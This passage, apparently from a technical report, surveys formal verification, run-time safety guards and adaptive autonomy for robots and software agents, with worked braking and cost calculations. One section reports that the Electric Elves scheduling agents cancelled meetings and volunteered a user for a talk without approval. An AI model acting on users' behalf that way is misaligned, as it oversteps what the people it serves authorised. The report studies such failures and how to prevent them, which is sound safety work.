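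The verified agent lacks two important safety procedures, one for keeping the platoon safe when messages are delayed and one for breaking it up when the delay is too serious. When the researchers added them, the number of states grew so much that AJPF could not verify any property. Breaking up a platoon returns control to several drivers at once, perhaps at short notice. The proof therefore covers orderly changes in the level of autonomy but not this emergency change, where a mistake would probably be most dangerous.

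When a system takes over another task from the driver, engineers can sometimes keep most of their old proofs. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) adds a controller for changing lanes, which the earlier study had left to the driver. Each vehicle first claims space in the next lane, then reserves it if no other vehicle has claimed or reserved it. The new controller only restricts what the vehicle can do, so the agent's earlier safety properties still hold, and the researchers did not need to repeat the long check. They still had to show that the system could not get stuck, since a controller that blocked every movement would also never do anything unsafe.

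### Different methods for different parts

The platoon needed two methods, and a robot with more kinds of component may need several. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, gave a simulated version of NASA's Mars rover an agent that let it patrol between waypoints without a human driver. It had to skip waypoints with high radiation and keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind. They verified it in four ways:

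- AJPF checked the agent's decisions. For example, if the rover sets out for a waypoint, it eventually believes it has arrived.
- Dafny, a language whose tools prove that programs meet written conditions, checked how the agent interprets readings from its surroundings. One result was that the rover takes no action until its wheels, arm and mast are ready.
- A model checker called FDR4 checked the messages between the agent's software and the hardware. Every command that a component sends, for example, eventually gets a result.
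- Run-time monitors checked during operation that the surroundings matched what the Dafny proof had assumed.

AJPF can check only agent programs, so it could not have verified the messages. Cardoso and colleagues also considered it infeasible at the time to verify the rover's C++ and Python code directly, so they used monitors there.

One of their conditions requires the program to classify the surroundings as "fine" if wind speed and radiation are both below 5. A program that classified all surroundings as fine, even during a radiation storm, would satisfy it. Developers need to add a second condition for dangerous readings, because a proof tool checks only the conditions it is given.

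To combine the four separate proofs into a proof about the rover, engineers write down what each part *assumes* about its inputs and *guarantees* about its outputs, then check that every assumption matches a guarantee from another part. *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues, 2019) does this in first-order logic, a common mathematical language, and uses the results to guide the verification of each part by whatever method suits it, including testing.

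Dennis and colleagues' cruise-control study combines a proof about a car's motion with a proof about the agent controlling it. Other researchers had already proved that a car will not hit the one in front if it accelerates only when the distance between them satisfies a certain formula. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that could pursue goals, such as driving at the speed limit, and accelerate at the driver's request. They proved that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. Together, the two proofs rule out a collision with the car in front if the car calculates the safe distance correctly and moves as the first proof assumes.

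This last condition involves physical engineering. Frequent switching can cause instability, which needs a separate analysis because the proof about the agent does not cover what the controllers do between its orders.

### States and hours

In *Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations*, Webster, Dennis and colleagues (2020) handled scale differently, by checking a model instead of the program. In their model, a rover films, carries tools and collects samples for an astronaut, who may change plans at any time or dismiss the rover and work alone. One safety property says that if the astronaut decides to leave the habitat, the rover eventually starts sending video. All the properties held, but "eventually" does not ensure that the video starts before the airlock opens.

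The table compares the sizes and times of the searches. The properties differ from row to row.

| Study | What the search covered | States | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dennis and colleagues | One satellite, no failures | 33 | 10 s |
| | One satellite, one thruster may fail | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| | One satellite, three thrusters may fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| | Lead satellite, formation changes | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |
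| Kamali and colleagues | One vehicle's agent | not given | about 12 h |
| | Timing of a four-vehicle platoon | not given | under 3 s |
| Webster and colleagues | Astronaut's possible choices | 440,960 | 11.7 s |
| | Video when the astronaut leaves | 1,498,157 | 70.3 s |

In the largest search by Webster and colleagues, the checker covered about 21,000 states a second, while AJPF covered three or four a second in its largest satellite search. The comparison is rough because the computers and the definitions of a state differ, but checking real code is clearly far slower. The advantage of checking real code is that the result applies to the program that will control the machine, whereas a proof about a model may miss an error in that program.

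More inputs make both kinds of search harder. Five yes-or-no perceptions have 32 combinations, and twenty have over a million. Researchers often respond by narrowing what they check. Webster and colleagues first modelled a 12-hour working day, but it took too long to check, so they cut it to five hours. They argue that the missing hours only repeated the same choices. That is reasonable if the rover's behaviour does not depend on what happened earlier in the day. But a robot that counts its planning failures, as the inspection robot does, might go wrong only in the ninth hour.

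In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fisher proposes dealing with the problem of scale by keeping the agent as small as possible. He says that proofs about very large agents are likely to be infeasible, and hopes that 1,000 logical rules, or even 100, can do what a network with 100,000 nodes does. A rule about when to change autonomy level may well fit into a program of that size, but the route planner and the camera software will not.

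### Learned components

A neural network has no written beliefs or plans for AJPF to inspect. Fisher, Dennis and Webster would use such networks only in the layers below the agent, where a network might recognise people in camera images but would not decide what to do about them. The proof would then cover what the agent does with the network's output, whether or not that output is correct.

The approach is much less useful if the network also chooses the autonomy level. In a 2026 workshop report, Farrell and colleagues describe choosing between rules and machine learning as a compromise, because rule-based decision-making is often easier to verify, while machine learning usually scales better. A designer who wants proof can require written rules for changing levels, though this may reduce performance. If the robot learns new rules after deployment, the old proof no longer covers it.

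### The cost of proof

In the interview, Fisher calls formal verification "quite costly". AI systems can now write proofs that a computer checks, which should bring the cost down.

For robots, proofs that take less effort could remove some of the limits described above. A logical proof can cover a vast number of states without checking each one, so it might succeed for the platoon's emergency procedures, where AJPF failed. Proofs might also cover the kind of ordinary code that Cardoso and colleagues had to leave to run-time monitors.

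Easier proofs would not solve problems that arise outside the program. The inspection robot relies on a camera that gets dirty and brakes that wear out. Even if an AI system could prove in an afternoon that the robot never sets off while its program registers a person nearby, the plant would still have to find out how often the camera misses someone in a dark gallery.

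## The case for guarding an unproved controller at run time

Some software, such as the inspection robot's route planner, is too large to prove correct. It can instead be left unproved, with a small guard placed between it and the motors. The guard passes on safe commands and takes over when a command is unsafe. Only the guard then needs a proof, however complicated the other software becomes.

A run-time guard suits systems that change their level of autonomy because the proof that it works does not depend on who or what gives the commands. If the guard can always stop the robot in time, it can do so whether an operator is steering at level 1 or the route planner is steering at level 4. As long as the guard runs at every level, the same proof covers every order in which the levels can follow one another, so this one requirement does not have to be checked separately for each of the million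 possible histories of a shift.

### From sorting lists to flying aircraft

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts lists correctly but can't prove the same of a fast one. They can still use the fast program if they allow it only to rearrange the items and then check that the result is in order, which is easy. If the result fails the check or arrives late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a person could do the fast program's job.

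When software controls a machine, often no check can establish whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether the machine would still be recoverable after carrying out the command. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the others without proof that they are correct. This is the *Simplex architecture*, and work on it goes back at least to *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995).

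Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and specific to that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

Aviation engineers now call this kind of protection *run-time assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the unproved controller was a person. A student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

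The standards body ASTM has written the approach into a standard for uncrewed aircraft, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), and lists that edition as active. The standard is meant for functions, including machine learning, that were not developed to the usual aerospace standards. Manufacturers can also upgrade such a function after certification with less new paperwork, since the guard stays the same.

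### The parts of a guard

A guarded system has a main controller, a run-time monitor, a switching rule and a fallback controller. On the inspection robot, the main controller is the joystick or the route planner, whichever is steering at the time. The monitor could be a laser scanner and a wheel-speed sensor, with a short program that calculates the distance to the nearest obstacle. The switching rule compares that distance with the robot's stopping distance, and the fallback controller applies the brakes. ASTM adds a component that checks the sensor data before the monitor uses it.

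Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify when they use a guard. Faults in the main controller must not be able to corrupt the guard, the guard must run on time, and the fallback must work despite every fault the designers allowed for. A guard that runs on the same computer as the route planner could lose the first two properties if the planner crashes or uses up all the processing time.

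### When the inspection robot must brake

Suppose the robot is heading straight for an obstacle at speed v. If d seconds pass between the monitor's reading and the moment the brakes take hold, the robot covers a distance of v × d. It then slows at a constant rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The guard must therefore switch to the brakes while the gap still exceeds

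v × d + v²/(2a).

At 1 m/s, with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 metre to stop. At 2 m/s it needs 1 + 2 = 3 metres, so doubling the speed triples the stopping distance.

The formula assumes the obstacle stays still. A person walking toward the robot at 1.5 m/s keeps closing the gap until the robot has stopped, which takes d + v/a seconds. The table adds that distance and shows the effect of a wet floor that halves the deceleration.

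| Robot's speed | Floor | Obstacle | Gap needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m/s | dry | still | 1.00 m |
| 2 m/s | dry | still | 3.00 m |
| 1 m/s | wet | still | 1.50 m |
| 1 m/s | dry | person approaching | 3.25 m |
| 1 m/s | wet | person approaching | 5.25 m |
| 0.5 m/s | wet | person approaching | 2.75 m |

A guard with the wrong settings can fail even if its program is correct. If the guard is set for a dry floor but the floor is wet, and it starts braking the robot one metre from a pole, the robot hits the pole at about 0.7 m/s.

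The monitor also takes readings only at intervals, and the main controller may speed up between them. Hobbs and colleagues therefore predict the state that the next command would produce and test that instead of the present state. Suppose the inspection robot's guard runs every tenth of a second, and the planner commands the robot to accelerate from 1 m/s at 1 m/s². By the next reading, the robot will have moved 0.105 metres and reached 1.1 m/s. It will then need 1.155 metres to stop on a dry floor, so the guard should reject the command unless the gap to a stationary obstacle is now more than 1.26 metres.

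### The condition behind the rule

The braking rule is a special case of the condition that the fallback must be able to keep the system safe from every state in which the switch can occur. Hobbs and colleagues express this condition using a *safe set* of states. Every state in the set meets the safety requirement, and the fallback never takes the machine out of the set. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time.

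The guard lets a command through only if the next state will be in the safe set, and otherwise uses the fallback. A machine that starts in the set can never leave it, because at each step either the command or the fallback keeps it there. The proof does not depend on how the main controller works, so it holds for a neural network, a tired operator or a program with bugs, and it doesn't get harder as the controller grows.

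But "every state" is a demanding condition. If the inspection robot brakes hard on a ramp with its arm extended, it might tip over. The designers would have to prevent that combination or find a gentler fallback with a longer stopping distance.

Engineers can work out the safe set in advance, as with the braking formula, but this soon becomes intractable for complicated machines. They can instead simulate the fallback while the machine is running. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path of its pull-up manoeuvre and takes over when that path comes too close to the terrain on its map. Longer predictions are less reliable because sensor noise and model errors have more time to build up.

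Simulation also removes the need to prove the fallback correct beforehand. If the machine's latest plan fails the check, it follows the last plan that passed. That plan must end in a state where the machine can safely remain, such as a standstill.

ASTM's standard defines "coverage" as the conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can deal with it, and it requires designers to ensure that the system operates only in those conditions. If steam blocks the inspection robot's scanner, the robot is outside the guard's coverage even though its brakes work.

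### Changing one command and leaving the level alone

A *safety filter* intervenes more gently. It alters a single command and leaves the main controller in charge, so the autonomy level stays the same. The filter picks the safe command closest to the command u_des from the main controller, by finding the u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖² subject to the safety constraints at that moment.

Suppose the inspection robot is moving slowly on a dry floor, 0.8 metres from a pole, and the route planner outputs a command of 1 m/s. The braking formula gives a highest safe speed of 0.86 m/s at that distance, so the filter lowers the command to that speed. The permitted speed falls as the robot approaches the pole, so the robot slows down smoothly instead of braking hard at the last moment. This method requires more computation, and the designers must show that at least one safe command exists in every state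 the robot can reach.

In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, engineers often call such a guard a *shield*. It can also run during training, so that a robot can learn to avoid people without hitting them.

The operator may not notice the filter, because it does not change the level of autonomy. An operator who pushes the joystick fully forward and gets half speed could easily suspect a fault, so the display should show when the filter is acting.

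### Giving control back

After the fallback takes over, the system needs a rule for when the main controller may resume. The simplest rule is to return control as soon as the danger condition ends, but this works badly for the inspection robot. A stationary robot needs no stopping distance, so the guard would release the brakes as soon as the robot stopped. The planner would then drive forward, the guard would brake again, and the robot would jerk its way toward the obstacle.

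Hobbs and colleagues call this an "unlatched" design. A "latched" guard keeps control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time, a particular position or a person's approval. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. The inspection robot might wait until the gap has exceeded two metres for three seconds, which combines hysteresis with a dwell time. If the obstacle is a wall, the gap will never widen while the robot waits, so the robot also needs to be able to back away or call a person.

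Returning control to the main controller also has to be safe. The machine should be well inside the safe set, and the problem that triggered the guard should be gone, or the main controller will repeat the error. ASTM's standard requires designers to prevent harmful jolts during a switch and advises them to prevent frequent switching.

### A stop rule for a nuclear inspection robot

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a guard for a real inspection robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini. The robot navigates using a laser scanner and widely used software packages that lack formal proofs. The guard's one rule is to stop immediately if an obstacle is within 5 cm. A small agent written in Gwendolen applies the rule, and when it orders a stop, a separate program replaces the navigation software's speed commands with zero.

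The researchers checked the agent with AJPF. They modelled the override program in Dafny and proved that the model sends only zero speeds during a stop and otherwise forwards commands unchanged. In a simulated nuclear waste store, the robot came too close to walls so often that they had to adjust its route planner, and the override program still stopped it several times afterwards. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and the robot stopped every time.

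The proof about the agent shows only that if the agent believes the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes the robot has stopped. The agent's only plan adds the belief "stopped" straight after ordering the stop, so this property would hold even if the brakes had failed. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that the property sets no deadline and that the proof does not cover sensing errors, message delays or the motors.

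The 5 cm rule also does not depend on speed. With a deceleration of 1 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, 5 cm is enough to stop in only below about 0.23 m/s, well below walking speed. The guard and the navigation software also share a scanner and a computer, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and want to separate the guard from the navigation software in a final version. Even so, the repeated stops in simulation are good evidence that ordinary navigation software needs a guard.

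### A filter for a humanoid at electrical switches

In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on a person's commands. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset moved the arms of a Unitree G1 humanoid to work one of two neighbouring wall switches without touching the other. The robot's head camera first measured the scene, and software represented the other switch and the walls as boxes.

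The filter checked about 50 times a second whether the next command would keep the tool at least 5 cm from every box, and changed the command if it would not. It also let the tool cover at most 35% of the remaining distance to that margin in one step. A tool 6 cm from a box has 1 cm left, so it could move at most 3.5 mm closer before the next check. If the operator kept pushing against the margin, a latched fallback withdrew the arm to its starting position, and the operator had to recalibrate and explicitly resume.

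The operator did 12 rounds, six from each of two standing positions. In each round, the operator tried to work the chosen switch and then deliberately steered toward the other. The robot worked the chosen switch in 10 rounds and never worked the wrong one. Both failures came when the operator had changed the target, and the operator blamed them on the arm's limited reach. The fallback withdrew the arm in 11 rounds. The smallest measured gap was 49.04 mm, slightly less than the 50 mm margin, because the arm lagged behind its commands.

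Twelve rounds without an error are encouraging but can't establish a low error rate. If the robot worked the wrong switch in one round out of five, it would have about a 7% chance of completing 12 rounds without an error. The switches carried no current, and Liu and colleagues compared filtered with unfiltered control only in simulation. The simulated robot completed all nine runs safely with a more elaborate filter, which also restricted which finger could touch a button, and five of nine without a filter.

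The trials also exposed weaknesses in the guard. In one round the tool moved past the edge of a box, the software could no longer compute the constraints, and the arm froze for 61 seconds until the operator stepped in. At one standing position the researchers tried, the arm's starting position was only 4.92 cm from the wrong switch. A fallback has to end somewhere safe, but this one would have withdrawn the tool to a place inside the forbidden margin. The software now requires at least 10 cm of clearance at the starting position before work begins.

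### Dangers the guard does not cover

The main objection to guards is that they protect only against dangers that they can sense and that somebody has specified. A guard that enforced only a distance rule would let the inspection robot drive through a radioactive puddle and spread contamination along the hall. A guard also doesn't make the robot good at its job, and both ASTM and Hobbs and colleagues warn against using one to make up for a poor main controller.

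Bad sensor data can make the guard itself a hazard. If its navigation data were wrong, Auto GCAS could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore made it monitor the systems it depends on and not intervene when one of them has failed. This is sensible with an alert pilot on board, but the aircraft loses the guard's protection whenever one of those systems fails.

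Designers can add more rules, but the rules may conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft about to hit the ground and enter a forbidden zone. One design deals with the most critical danger first, even if the aircraft then enters the zone. A single guard that handles all the dangers together can respond better but costs much more to develop. Each new rule also reduces the simplicity that was the reason for trusting the guard.

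### When stopping is dangerous

Braking is an unusually convenient fallback, but Benjumea and colleagues point out that even a ground robot may be unsafe after it stops, for instance if it stops next to a hazard. They would like their robot to be able to return to a door, which is much harder to verify than stopping.

An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback might be to circle in clear airspace, which is safe only while the fuel lasts. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines that retraces its path and lands if, for example, it loses its signal. It has to do this without GPS and without hitting the walls, so the fallback needs some of the navigation abilities that made the main controller hard to verify.

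In medicine, the right fallback depends on the task. Sha's example is a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. The pump can withhold a dose, since an overdose could kill the patient and a delay usually only prolongs pain. A surgical robot could injure the patient either by freezing with a needle in moving tissue or by pulling the needle out. The only fallback may be a surgeon, who must be able to take over in time.

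The case for a guard is strongest when a safe state is always close by and simple to reach. Otherwise, verifying the fallback involves much of the same difficulty as verifying the main controller.

### The price of caution

A guard that intervenes too early can ruin the mission, and people may then switch it off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough to get the system switched off. The designers therefore made doing no harm their first requirement, not interfering their second, and preventing collisions their third.

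In 1995, researchers studied what pilots would count as interference by having them dive toward the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic pull-up would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still work. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, or turn the system off.

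The same trade-off applies to the inspection robot. If its guard always assumes a wet floor and an approaching person, the robot must keep a gap of 5.25 metres at 1 m/s, so it could not drive at that speed in a five-metre gallery while anyone else was there. At half that speed the gap is 2.75 metres, and the robot could work in part of the gallery, but each drive would take twice as long.

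## The case for systems that learn and re-check their own level

The designers of the inspection robot's guard can't know in advance which galleries will be dry and empty, so they have to assume a wet floor and an approaching person everywhere. They face the same problem when they decide where the robot may act alone. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* argues that a system's exact competence is hard to determine at design time, and that early tests can make it look more competent than it is. Designers therefore risk wasting the operator's time if they are too cautious, or giving the robot more autonomy than it can handle if they are too optimistic.

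The alternative is to let the robot start with modest permissions and learn where it can act alone from experience, within limits it cannot remove. Whenever learning changes its plans, the robot rechecks that they meet its requirements.

### An assistant that learned when to act alone

The Electric Elves were software agents that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and chose speakers for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had an agent called Friday, which had to decide when to act on its own and when to ask its user. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) call this adjustable autonomy in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, but it is adaptive autonomy as this report uses the term.

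In the first version, Friday learned two decision trees, which are branching series of tests. One predicted what the user would want done, and the other predicted whether the user would want Friday to do it without asking. When the second tree predicted that the user would want to be asked, Friday asked and waited indefinitely for an answer, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers therefore made Friday act alone if the user did not answer within five minutes.

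This led to some serious mistakes:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- Another Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

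Each five-minute delay followed the learned rule, but together the delays were absurd. The rule also ignored how much harm a wrong decision could do. More training might eventually have fixed both problems, but Scerri and colleagues thought it would take a very large amount of data.

### Planning who decides, and for how long

Their solution was to have Friday plan a sequence of handovers in advance, which they call a *transfer-of-control strategy*. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the agent, and D changes the arrangements to allow more time, for instance by postponing the meeting. The rule that failed was H(5)A, which gives the human five minutes to decide before the decision passes to the agent. Under HDA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and only then decides for itself.

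The expected value of a strategy is

∫ P(t) × (Q(t) − W(t)) dt,

where P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of that decision, and W(t) is the cost of having waited so long. Postponing the meeting has its own cost but lowers W. The agent should take control back if, at some point, the expected cost of more waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the human's decision and its own.

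For a small meeting with the user in the office, Scerri and colleagues calculated a value of 14.8 for acting at once, 41.9 for asking and then acting, and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than acting at once. No single strategy suited every case, which explains why one fixed time limit had failed.

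The second version of Friday chose its strategies with a *Markov decision process*, a model that gives the probability and value of each action's results. Users could also forbid actions or outcomes, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, and the planner then rejected every plan that had any chance of leading to them, however valuable the plan looked. The position requires enforced limits like this one, but the limit holds only if the model includes every way of reaching the forbidden outcome.

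Ten people used the new version from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes unprompted. It never repeated the first version's serious mistakes, and its remaining errors were mostly requests made a few minutes too early. This improvement is good evidence for planning ahead, though the users included the developers and a bad decision could only waste time or cause embarrassment. Some users also adapted to Friday by arriving a minute or two early so that it would not treat them as late.

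As keeping colleagues waiting became more harmful, Friday's plans included more requests for help at first, but then fewer. When waiting was very harmful, Friday acted alone even though its decisions were poor, because a slow reply was too risky. This makes such a system harder to predict, since an operator might expect it to ask for help more often as the stakes rise.

### Pairing every action with a level

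A *competence-aware system* applies similar planning to a robot's autonomy levels. Each state in its model pairs a situation with a level, and each action also includes a level, as in "drive to the next gauge at level 3". The inspection robot's simple model already has such states, combining 800 situations with four levels to give 3,200 states.

An *autonomy profile* lists the levels the robot may use for each action in each situation, and the planner can choose only from that list. The researchers recommend a short list wherever failure would have serious consequences. In one of their simulations, a car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. It could use levels 1 and 2 before it crossed the line, but only levels 1 and 3 once it was in the oncoming lane, because stopping to wait for approval was no longer safe.

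To compare levels, the planner has to predict where each one will take the robot. Let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that the robot's own action a takes it from situation s to situation s′, and let τ(s, a, s′) be the same probability when a person takes control. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, set out the rule for each level:

| Level | Probability of reaching s′ |
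| --- | --- |
| 1. A person drives | τ(s, a, s′) |
| 2. The robot asks first | P(approve) × T(s, a, s′) + P(refuse) × [s′ = s] |
| 3. A person can override | P(no override) × T(s, a, s′) + P(override) × τ(s, a, s′) |
| 4. The robot acts alone | T(s, a, s′) |

The term [s′ = s] equals 1 if the robot stays where it is and 0 otherwise. The robot estimates τ and the probabilities of approval, refusal and override from its experience with the person. It then chooses the allowed level with the lowest expected cost, which includes the action, the person's effort and any extra cost the designers assign to a level.

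The robot can only guess how a person will respond at a level it has never used, so it sometimes tries the level just above or below its present one. It does so more often if that level's expected cost is low. If the profile does not allow the new level, the robot must first ask a person for permission. The researchers call this *gated exploration*.

### One choice of level

Suppose the inspection robot has to cross a cluttered gallery where its profile allows levels 1 to 3. The score for a crossing is the robot's time plus the operator's time, in minutes, and lower is better.

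- At level 1, the operator drives for 4 minutes, which costs 8.
- At level 2, the operator spends 1 minute checking the proposed path while the robot waits, which costs 2. If the operator approves, the robot drives for 3 minutes and the total is 5. If not, the operator drives and the total is 10. With approval probability p, the expected cost is 10 − 5p.
- At level 3, the operator watches a 3-minute drive, which costs 6. If an override raises the total to 10 and has probability r, the expected cost is 6 + 4r.

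| Level | Before any feedback (p = r = 0.5) | After feedback (p = 0.9, r = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 6.4 |

The robot starts at level 2, tries level 3, and then returns to level 2. The highest permitted level does not always take the least operator time, because supervision can take longer than approval.

Level 4 would cost only 3, so the robot will choose it as soon as it is permitted. This holds even with a 5% chance that the robot gets stuck and loses 30 minutes. That risk raises the cost of level 4 to 4.5, but it also raises the cost of level 2, to 6.85, because the rule uses the same T for approved and unsupervised drives. The model therefore leaves out the benefit of the operator refusing exactly those drives that would have gone wrong. Unless the designers add a cost to level 4 to make up for this, only the operator's refusal keeps the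 robot from acting alone.

### What the convergence theorem promises

The researchers define a system's *competence* in a situation as the level that would be cheapest if the robot knew exactly how the person responds. They proved that a robot using gated exploration will eventually choose that level everywhere, whatever its first guesses about the person. The theorem has several conditions:

- The person nearly always responds in the same way to the same request, and these habits do not change over time.
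- The robot keeps encountering every combination of situation and action, and its estimates of the person's responses settle down.
- The person is willing to permit the cheapest level and every level on some path to it.

The last condition matters because the robot explores one level at a time. If an operator would accept level 4 in the gallery but never level 3, the robot stays stuck at level 2.

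The researchers tested the system only in simulation. A delivery robot repeatedly crossed a campus that had road crossings and doors, and the table shows the percentage of its actions at each level of autonomy.

| Level | First run | Run 25 | Run 100 | Run 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 45.8 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 41.7 | 12.5 | 81.8 | 87.5 |

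By run 150, after about 275 responses from the simulated person, the robot chose the lowest-cost level in almost every situation it could still reach on its route. When the route changed at random, it took about 450 runs and 375 responses to reach that point across the whole campus. The simulated car chose the lowest-cost level in nearly 90% of situations after fewer than 60 responses. These results suggest that a person would not have to give much feedback, but they measure cost, not safety. A robot that always chooses the lowest-cost level can still have accidents that its model leaves out.

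### Harm on the way

The theorem describes what happens in the long run. It does not limit how many mistakes the robot makes while learning, and those mistakes can hurt people. On the campus, the expected cost of a delivery rose sharply in the early runs before it fell.

Gated exploration reduces this risk. So does a run-time guard, whose proof still holds while the robot learns.

Another danger is that a robot stops learning from people once it reaches level 4, because it no longer gets approvals, refusals or overrides. The simulated car ended up passing obstacles entirely at level 4, so it received no further feedback. If the inspection robot earned level 4 in a gallery where the floor later became slippery, nothing in this scheme would lower its level.

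*The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for software agents, addresses this problem by treating promotion and demotion differently. The agent has a separate autonomy level for each skill and cannot promote itself. Beyond the entry level, each promotion requires both evidence that the agent is competent at that skill and a recorded authorisation from a person. Demotion happens automatically when the quality of the work falls. For the inspection robot, this would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on a person watching, such as how often the robot brakes hard or has to replan its route.

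### When the person is wrong

A competence-aware system learns what its operator will accept, which may differ from what it can do. If the operator underestimates the system, it will settle at a low level of autonomy. If the operator approves everything, the system will learn that approval is certain, and the operator may also grant it level 4 too easily. Both operators are perfectly consistent, so both satisfy the theorem's first condition. Basich and colleagues concede that the theorem "says nothing about the quality" of the competence the system reaches.

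Correct feedback can look inconsistent if the robot's model leaves out something the operator considers. For example, a robot may be able to open light doors but not heavy ones, while its model does not record how heavy a door is. If the operator approves every light door and refuses every heavy one, the answers will seem random to the robot. Basich and colleagues therefore had the robot look for situations in which it could not confidently predict the operator's response, then search its unused sensor data for a feature that would explain the responses. In a simulated delivery task, the robot found the missing features and performed better than one with a fixed model. The method can't detect an operator who is consistently mistaken, because it looks for problems only where responses are inconsistent.

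Even if learning gave the plant's managers an accurate picture of the robot's competence, they would still have to decide how much autonomy to allow it. Feng and colleagues point out that designers may want a highly capable agent to stop regularly for a user's comments.

### Checking the plan again after each change

Learning can invalidate an earlier proof, so Gordon (2011) proposed in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* that agents re-check their plans after every change, quickly enough to keep working. Gordon wanted agents to be adaptive, predictable and timely at once.

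Gordon represents each plan as a *finite-state automaton*, a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow is labelled with the actions that move the agent from one state to the next. In the main example, a rover far from base collects samples on another planet and passes them to a second rover, which delivers them to a lander. The lander transmits data to Earth, pauses, or receives deliveries. Engineers combine the three plans into a joint plan and check two kinds of property before launch:

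- *Invariance* properties forbid something. For example, the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting.
- *Response* properties require something to follow. For example, if the far rover delivers samples, the lander eventually receives a delivery.

Some kinds of learning can't break a property that engineers have already proved. If an agent deletes an arrow from its plan or removes an action from an arrow, the new plan allows only sequences of actions that the old plan also allowed. Those sequences all satisfied the property, so the agent doesn't need to check again. For instance, if the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can drop "transmit" from its plan immediately.

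Gordon's properties apply only to infinite sequences. A deletion that leaves the robot with nothing to do therefore doesn't violate any of them, so the agent has to check separately that its plan is still useful.

Adding an arrow or an action can break either an invariance property or a response property. Within a single plan, an agent can redirect an action without breaking invariance properties if the action now leads to a state the agent could already enter directly from the same place, or leaves the agent where it is. Either change can still break a response property, because the agent may now loop forever without responding.

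When several agents each have their own plan, only deletions are safe without another check. Even a change that keeps an agent in its current state can be dangerous. For example, the lander might learn to continue transmitting at a moment when it used to switch to receiving. The second rover, following its unchanged plan, has just collected samples and starts to deliver them while the lander is still transmitting. The invariance property forbids this combination.

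These results support treating promotion and demotion differently. Removing level 4 from a plan that lets the inspection robot use levels 2 and 4 in a gallery preserves every proved property, but adding level 4 to a plan that lacked it requires a new check.

### How much time incremental checking saves

For changes that do need checking, Gordon avoids repeating the whole search. If learning changed what an agent does after one action in one state, the new search starts from the joint states that include that state and first follows only that action. It can skip what the agents could do before reaching that point because the change doesn't affect it.

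When an agent adds an action to an existing arrow, the check can be even simpler. The change gives the agent no new states to reach, so for an invariance property it only has to check whether the added action is forbidden. For a response property, a similar quick test compares the added action with the trigger and the required response.

Gordon timed these methods on randomly generated plans for three agents. In the larger experiments, each agent had 45 states, and the joint plan had over a million entries. Each running time in the table is the average of 30 runs.

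| Change | Property | Full check | Incremental check | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
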